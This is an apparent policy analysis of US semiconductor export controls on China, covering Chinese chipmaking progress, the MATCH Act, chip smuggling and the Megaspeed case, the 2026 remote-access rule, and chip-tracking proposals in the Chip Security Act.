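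SMIC had also begun making 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 controls. The research firm TechInsights found one in a bitcoin-mining machine that July. Naura, a leading Chinese maker of chip equipment, increased its revenue from about 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 15 billion in 2022 and 30 billion in 2024. Its revenue thus grew at a faster rate in the two years before the controls than in the two years after, although the earlier restrictions on Huawei and SMIC may already have encouraged buyers to switch to Chinese suppliers.

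Despite the state's ambitions, China had not become self-sufficient in chips. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 17% of the chips the country used in 2021, and that Chinese-owned companies made less than 7%. Private buyers preferred foreign products because they were better. American restrictions gave those buyers their own reason to help domestic suppliers, which years of official plans had failed to do. The state also added money, raising 344 billion yuan in 2024 for a third round of its chip fund, about as much as the first two rounds together.

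By contrast, there is good evidence that controls on chipmaking machines slow China's chip industry. SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips in 2022, and four years later its best process is still in the 5-to-7-nanometre class. TSMC has meanwhile put 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes into production. The most important control is probably the Dutch refusal to export extreme ultraviolet machines, which dates from 2019. Because that refusal came before the October 2022 rule, it is less clear how much the rule added.

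### American suppliers and the Soviet example

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by Matteo Crosignani, found that American firms whose Chinese customers came under export controls often stopped selling even to Chinese customers the controls did not cover. These suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value, and the economists found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

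This supports the claim that controls open a market for Chinese substitutes, and a larger one than the law requires. But the study followed American suppliers, so it can't show how good the substitutes were. A 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, found little evidence of damage to innovation at American chip firms. The boom in AI spending would make such damage hard to see, because most of these firms gained far more business elsewhere.

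From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet Union and other communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. In the late 1960s Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and their industry stayed years behind. Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that relying on copying meant it would always trail the industry it copied. Central planning and a weak consumer market also held Soviet manufacturers back, so CoCom's effect is hard to isolate. Both problems are less severe in China.

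An embargo can delay a country's projects and also push it to make the embargoed goods itself. In 1962 NATO countries agreed to stop selling the Soviet Union large steel pipes for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. The embargo probably delayed the pipeline by about a year, and Soviet factories learned to make the pipes. Whether the embargo succeeded depends on how much that year was worth. The same is true of the controls on AI chips, though the lithography machines used to make chips are far harder to build than pipes.

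### The MATCH Act and the allies

American toolmakers are not allowed to service their machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to end that difference. Its wording is identical in the House and Senate drafts of the defence bill (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act*).

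The latest version works as follows:

1. Allied governments have 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment.
2. If they don't, the United States applies its own rules to their companies' machines.
3. Servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories requires a licence.
4. Factories in China with non-Chinese owners are exempt.
5. The rules expire after five years.

The second step would rely on the foreign direct product rule, since ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines contain American technology. The expiry date matters because ChinaTalk expected an earlier version of the bill to make the controls nearly permanent. A version introduced in April also targeted whole companies (Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and two others) instead of individual factories. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that the bill's sponsors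 wanted to stop those firms from buying machines for older plants and moving them to advanced ones.

Servicing may matter more than new sales, because Chinese factories already own many of the machines they need, and engineers must keep adjusting them and replacing worn parts. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines could stop working within a year without this help. But many of the engineers are Chinese and could change employers. Chinese firms can also replace some parts, and their own etching and deposition machines are already close to what advanced chips require. They have no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines. A servicing ban would therefore be more likely to reduce output gradually than to halt it suddenly, and the loss would probably come from lithography.

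The bill may miss some equipment that Huawei will need later. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic to fit in more transistors without finer printing, and expects to use this in an Ascend chip by 2030. Most of the machines for bonding the layers come from European companies and need no export licence, according to Epoch AI. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. An April text before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have required officials to review "chokepoint" equipment every year, which could have brought these machines under export controls.

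The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the country "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and travelled to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise". The EU's trade commissioner has also voiced serious concerns (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). ASML warned Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. ASML has sales to protect, but the Dutch objection is also about who decides Dutch export policy, and a government that supported tight controls could still object on those grounds.

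Japan has restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023 but still lets its companies service machines in China. In September it protested against Chinese measures that limit its exports of a chipmaking chemical, as ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports. Japan might face similar pressure if it tightened its rules at Washington's request, although that dispute was not about the MATCH Act.

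ChinaTalk compares the bill with President Reagan's attempt in 1982 to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered their companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. A complete break with the allies is less likely this time. Reagan had given them little warning, whereas Washington has negotiated over chip tools for years. Europe also wanted the pipeline for its energy supply, while ASML's Chinese sales matter mainly to one company and its suppliers. The allies could still enforce the rules half-heartedly.

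### The figures that would decide it

Huawei will have used up most of its foreign stockpile by the end of 2026, so its output in 2027 will be the first good test of what China can make. If the MATCH Act becomes law in December, the allies' 150 days will end in May 2027, and the effect of a servicing ban should be visible by mid-2028.

| Figure | Estimate for 2026 | What would show the controls losing their grip |
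|---|---|---|
| Huawei's yearly output without foreign memory | 500,000 H100 equivalents | Well over 1 million in 2027 |
| CXMT wafers for HBM | 30,000 a month by December | More than 55,000 a month by the end of 2027 |
| CXMT's overall HBM yield | About 25% | 50% or more by the end of 2027 |
| Huawei's best new chip | Half an H100 | A match for Nvidia's B200, from 2024, before late 2028 |
| Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines | None in production | Chips for sale from such a machine before 2030 |

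CXMT's HBM output depends on both its wafer volume and its yield, so it would produce almost four times as much if it reached 55,000 wafers and doubled its yield. Confirming who made the dies and memory will require independent teardowns, because the 910C looked like a Chinese achievement until researchers opened it.

Prices would help separate the effect of the chip controls from that of the tool controls. If Ascend prices fell while SMIC and CXMT had idle capacity, demand would be limiting Ascend sales. Each Nvidia chip Washington withheld could then mean another sale for Huawei, and the case for selling Nvidia chips to China would be considerably stronger than in a shortage.

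## Can the controls reach diverted and rented chips?

Chinese factories make far fewer AI chips than Chinese developers want, so the value of the controls depends on keeping foreign chips from making up the difference. Chinese companies get restricted computing power in three main ways. Smugglers bring chips into China, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy them for data centres abroad, and data-centre companies in third countries buy them and rent Chinese companies remote access.

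Diverted and rented chips need different remedies. A customs officer or a tracking device might catch a smuggled chip, but neither helps when a developer in Hangzhou rents a chip that is where its export papers say it should be and trains a model on it remotely.

| Route | Where the chips are | Legal position before November 2026 | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | China | Illegal | 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
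| Foreign subsidiaries | Mostly outside China | Licence required since 2023, though exporters questioned whether the test still applied after May 2025 | No reliable separate estimate |
| Renting | Outside China | Mostly uncontrolled | Nearly a third of Chinese companies' advanced computing power by the end of 2027 (forecast) |

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of the computing power in China, while the Institute for Progress, which made the rental forecast, expects their share to be 7% in 2027. Both can be right, because the institute also counts chips that Chinese companies use abroad, and its figure is for two years later, when China should have more chips of its own.

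### Smuggling estimates and prosecutions

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers collect cases from court records, news reports and resellers' advertisements, then make assumptions about how much of the trade these represent. Using this method, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

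The largest American case became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. Prosecutors allege that the three diverted servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. In a smaller case in Texas, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people over about 400 A100s that reached China and other chips that did not.

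The Justice Department announced the Texas case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Selling the chip there without a licence remained a crime, but prosecutors now have to explain to courts why smuggling it is dangerous when another department is prepared to license it.

*Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments count six investigations and 17 defendants under the current administration, involving chips worth billions of dollars. The departments also claim to have imposed 18 times as much in export penalties as the Biden administration. They are probably comparing a narrower set of penalties, because Biden's officials fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, and 18 times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion.

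At $30,000 per H100 equivalent, Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is worth $9 billion to $48 billion. If the criminal cases cover $3 billion worth of chips, investigators have found between 6% and 33% of the trade. A rise in prosecutions could therefore mean that smuggling has grown or that investigators are catching more of it.

### Did subsidiaries have a year-long gap?

The parent-company test requires a licence for AI chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. It came into doubt in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had replaced the test with a worldwide licence requirement. Exporters could therefore no longer tell from the published regulations which requirement applied to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during this period which parts of the abandoned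 rule were still valid.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 31 May 2026 with guidance that the parent-company test still applied. The bureau held that there had never been a gap, so anyone who had sold chips to such a subsidiary without a licence had broken the law. Critics could reply that the bureau had left the question open for a year and was now closing a gap it did not want to admit.

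The bureau has the better argument about what the policy was. Its decision to drop a stricter requirement did not imply that it wanted to let Chinese companies buy freely abroad. Punishing exporters for sales made during that year would be harder to justify, because they could fairly say that the text of the regulations conflicted with the bureau's announcements.

The test also depends on identifying the ultimate parent. A Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner on paper passes, even if its funding and customers are Chinese.

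### Megaspeed

American officials have looked into all three routes at one company, Megaspeed International, which is based in Singapore and began as an offshoot of the Chinese games company 7Road. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes it as providing computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Officials have also investigated who really owns Megaspeed and whether it smuggled Nvidia chips into China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

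*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The figures may differ because the larger one covers agreements rather than recorded imports. Neither shows how many chips went on to China.

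The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) add in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The Malaysian government is checking whether chips brought into the country have since left it.

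Several of the most serious claims are allegations. American officials suspect that the former chief executive had links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and 黃 notes that the Justice Department has taken no public position. Singapore says its investigation of her is unrelated to espionage. *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the investigators declined to meet the general counsel, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December 2026.

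The case changed policy only after it became a scandal. Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned in the second week of November because of news about his relationship with the former executive, and reporters and members of Congress asked why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this in the White House Situation Room, according to a CNN report relayed by *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026). The day after Huang resigned, Bessent blamed Lutnick's department on television, saying "Commerce had the pen". Bessent claimed that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all wanted restrictions, according to *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

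This only partly excuses the other departments. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides on additions to the Entity List by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the listings, so it can delay them. President Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay had more to do with diplomacy than with a lack of evidence or staff.

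The Bureau of Industry and Security listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The six include Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned Singaporean company that had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Hours before the listing, Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang. *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026) reports that the board relied on advice from senior officials when it said his return posed no risk to national security.

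Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying chips. The listing lacks a footnote that the bureau often uses to extend such restrictions to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. The bureau replied that its rules on advanced chips already apply to foreign-made ones everywhere. That seems right for AI chips, because the bureau kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for them. The missing footnote could still matter for other foreign-made equipment that a data centre needs.

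### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

Before the November rule, renting chips was lawful in most cases because of how the bureau defined an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau said in a January 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations. A company in Kuala Lumpur that let a Chinese customer use its chips, for example, was selling a service, and no controlled item crossed a border.

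The new rule leaves most of that reasoning in place and controls the chips before they reach the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if all of the following are true:

- The goods are AI chips under 3A090, computers containing them under 4A090, or certain related items. High-bandwidth memory sold separately does not count.
- They are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5.
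- The exporter has "knowledge" of this when the transaction takes place.

Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask. The bureau expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Exporters therefore cannot avoid liability by asking no questions about a Malaysian data centre full of Chinese customers, but they may avoid it if they ask and are given a convincing lie.

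The number of chips that reach the threshold depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that provide 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,400 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 330 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 210 |

A cluster of 760 H200s is small by current standards. The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that calculate as fast as an H200, so it would have taken 760 H200s five months. A run of 10^26 operations would take the cluster more than ten years at 40% of peak speed. The threshold allows research and ordinary business software, but hardly the training of a leading model.

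A Japanese cloud company with 10,000 H200s in Osaka, for example, could rent 500 of them, or 7.9 million TPP, to its only Chinese-owned customer. The company would comply with the rule and could import more chips without a licence, however many Japanese or American customers it had.

Suppose the same customer also wants 400 H200s at the company's Tokyo site. The two sites share workloads and copy data to each other, so the bureau treats them as linked data centres and counts their chips together. The customer would have 900 H200s, or 14.2 million TPP, and the company would need a licence before providing them. It would need one even though every chip had entered Japan lawfully, because the rule also covers changes of use after export. A supplier that knew about the arrangement would need a licence to send more chips. The same would apply if the customer were registered in Japan but its ultimate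 parent was in China.

A customer that used the chips only for a commercial recommender system would not trigger the requirement. This exception probably helps companies such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommending videos. It is also hard to check, because the same H200 can both rank videos and train a language model, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may not know which job a chip is doing.

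The rule also covers any foreign-made server containing these chips, however small their share of its value. Foreign-made equipment is normally exempt from American rules if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value.

Data centres that already provided more than the threshold amount before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the 90-day period is for these existing data centres, although Johnson describes it as applying to companies with pending chip sales. Qualifying shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day period. The threat of future restrictions should work well on a cloud company that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but less well on one that already has all the chips it wants.

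### Five more countries

The same rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. American-owned buyers are exempt only from this requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence for chips it will rent to Chinese customers above the threshold.

The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export regime. Without such a threat, companies could move to another country. But the threat is awkward because Washington needs help from those countries' police and customs officers. According to Public Trust Tracker, Singapore asked for American help in the Megaspeed case in September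 2025 and said it had received "limited information or assistance".

The rule also gives chip designers in restricted destinations fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not an AI chip before a foreign factory makes it. The bureau wants more control over Chinese companies that use factories in third countries, as Huawei did when it obtained wafers from TSMC through a shell company.

### Is renting as harmful as owning?

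*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, says the rule aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. The bureau calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls", and the basic argument for it is strong. A Chinese company can train the same model on 5,000 rented H200s in Malaysia as on 5,000 in its own data centre next door, so if the owned chips threaten American security, the rented ones do too. The press release also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which agencies do not usually announce about their own regulations.

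Renting differs from owning in that a data centre can cut off a customer overnight, while a chip in Shanghai keeps working for years whatever Washington decides. The United States could therefore use rented computing power as leverage without losing the chips, provided it can see who is renting. This is an argument for licensing and monitoring rather than a ban, and the rule partly reflects it. Officials will review licence applications for renting case by case, whereas they normally refuse a Chinese company that wants to own the same chips in Malaysia. This gives Chinese companies another reason to rent.

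Industry has several practical objections. Data centres have to trace the ultimate owners of their customers and of anyone who resells their services. A company with many connected sites may find it hard to tell which count as linked. Morrison Foerster advises businesses to comment on the threshold and on how the bureau adds sites together, and suggests some may need to separate the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The rule took effect three days after the bureau made it public, and the bureau will take comments until 19 January 2027, so companies have to comply with definitions that may still change.

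The legal dispute is about past rentals. Morrison Foerster says the bureau made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already rented to Chinese companies. An operator can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, under which computing services fell outside the regulations. The bureau says exporting advanced chips "for" Chinese-headquartered companies already required a licence. A prosecutor might argue that this requirement covered servers that a data centre bought to fill one Chinese customer's order. The operator would reply that it had bought the servers for itself. If the bureau's view prevailed, companies could face penalties for business that their lawyers had reasonably told them was allowed.

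Congress could remove much of the doubt for the future. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican. It would allow the Commerce Department to control remote access much as it controls exports. The November rule applies only when chips move to an overseas data centre or someone changes their use there, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. A law could cover that case and would make it harder to argue in court that the bureau had exceeded its powers, but it would not help officials identify the real customer.

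### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip measures in the pending defence bill, targets smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a choice between data-centre inspections, company statements, and signals that reveal roughly where a chip is.

A location check uses the timing method proposed for international agreements, in which each millisecond a chip takes to respond adds at most 100 kilometres to its possible distance. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore queries a chip that should be just across the border in Johor. A response after 5 milliseconds places the chip within 500 kilometres. The nearest part of China is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so officials can rule out China without knowing which building the chip is in.

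A slow answer proves much less, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond could be in southern China or in Johor behind a congested network. The check therefore works well for clearing honest owners but less well for accusing dishonest ones. It also needs servers near the chips, and it gives less certainty in northern Vietnam, which is close to the Chinese border. If a chip never answers, officials have a reason to inspect it but no proof of smuggling.

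Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or who owns the company that holds it. For a chip rented to Moonshot in Malaysia, it would have shown only that the chip was in Malaysia. The Chip Security Act and the remote-access rule therefore complement each other.

Inspections can catch a large theft with surprisingly little work. If a share *m* of a data centre's chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* chips chosen at random from the sales records, their chance of finding at least one missing is

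1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If 5% of the chips are missing, checking 60 serial numbers gives inspectors a 95% chance of detecting that some are gone. If 1% are missing, they need to check about 300. These figures hold only if the sample is random and the owner has no time to prepare. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 because it mentions only "periodic" audits and leaves inspections optional. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about surprise is sound, and nuclear inspectors also rely on surprise.

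The March text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported chips. If the president signs it in December, the deadline would be December 2027. The department must choose from techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. It could choose signed statements from buyers, though these would add little to the promises exporters already collect. Combining location signals with surprise visits would add a great deal.

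In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the bill, says the company's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The commercial objection is probably stronger than the technical one. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about hidden controls in its chips, and a law requiring a tracking function would give customers elsewhere a reason to ask the same questions.

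### A small agency with a larger task

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The bureau's roughly 600 employees handle export controls on chips as well as machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and many other goods. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

By mid-February the bureau has to deal with applications from existing data centres, alongside new ones for five countries. If the defence bill passes, the bureau will also have a year to write the rules for chip security. Suppose one officer can visit a data centre, check its serial numbers and write a report in a week. An officer who did nothing else could visit 45 sites in a 45-week working year. Four more officers could bring the total to 225, and would cost very little compared with the value of the chips.

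Location signals would save some of this work by letting officers skip sites where every chip responds promptly. Finding the real owner of a customer would still be slow because it requires company records, bank records and help from foreign governments.

More money alone would not have solved the Megaspeed case. According to 黃, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened the case in 2024. Officials had inspected the company by June 2025, but the listing took until November 2026 because departments disagreed. A larger staff would have had to wait for the same decision.

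### Signs that enforcement is working

Megaspeed offers the clearest test. Liang reports that the company has hired an American law firm to make a complete inventory of its graphics processors. Independent inspectors could compare that inventory with Nvidia's sales records to determine how many chips are missing. If every chip were accounted for, Megaspeed would be cleared of large-scale smuggling, though not of hiding its owners. If tens of thousands were missing, the higher estimates of smuggling would become more believable.

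The 17 February deadline will test the remote-access rule. If Chinese companies rent as much computing power as the Institute for Progress believes, many data centres must be above the threshold, and the bureau should either receive many applications or see operators reduce their Chinese business. If it receives only a few and Chinese developers train abroad as much as before, operators are probably ignoring the rule or hiding their customers behind intermediaries. The bureau could publish the number of applications and how much computing power they cover without naming anyone.

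Prices in China would also help show whether enforcement is working. A server with eight H200s cost about three times as much there in October 2026 as a year earlier, but either strong demand or better enforcement could explain the increase. Comparing prices in China with prices abroad would help separate the two explanations. If the same server becomes much more expensive in China than in Singapore, smuggling has become riskier or more expensive, but if the two prices move together, enforcement has changed little.

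The most useful figure would be the share of randomly chosen chips that inspectors find where they should be. If the bureau checked 300 chips across Southeast Asia every quarter and found all of them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing. Unlike the number of arrests or the size of fines, that share would rise only if fewer chips disappeared.
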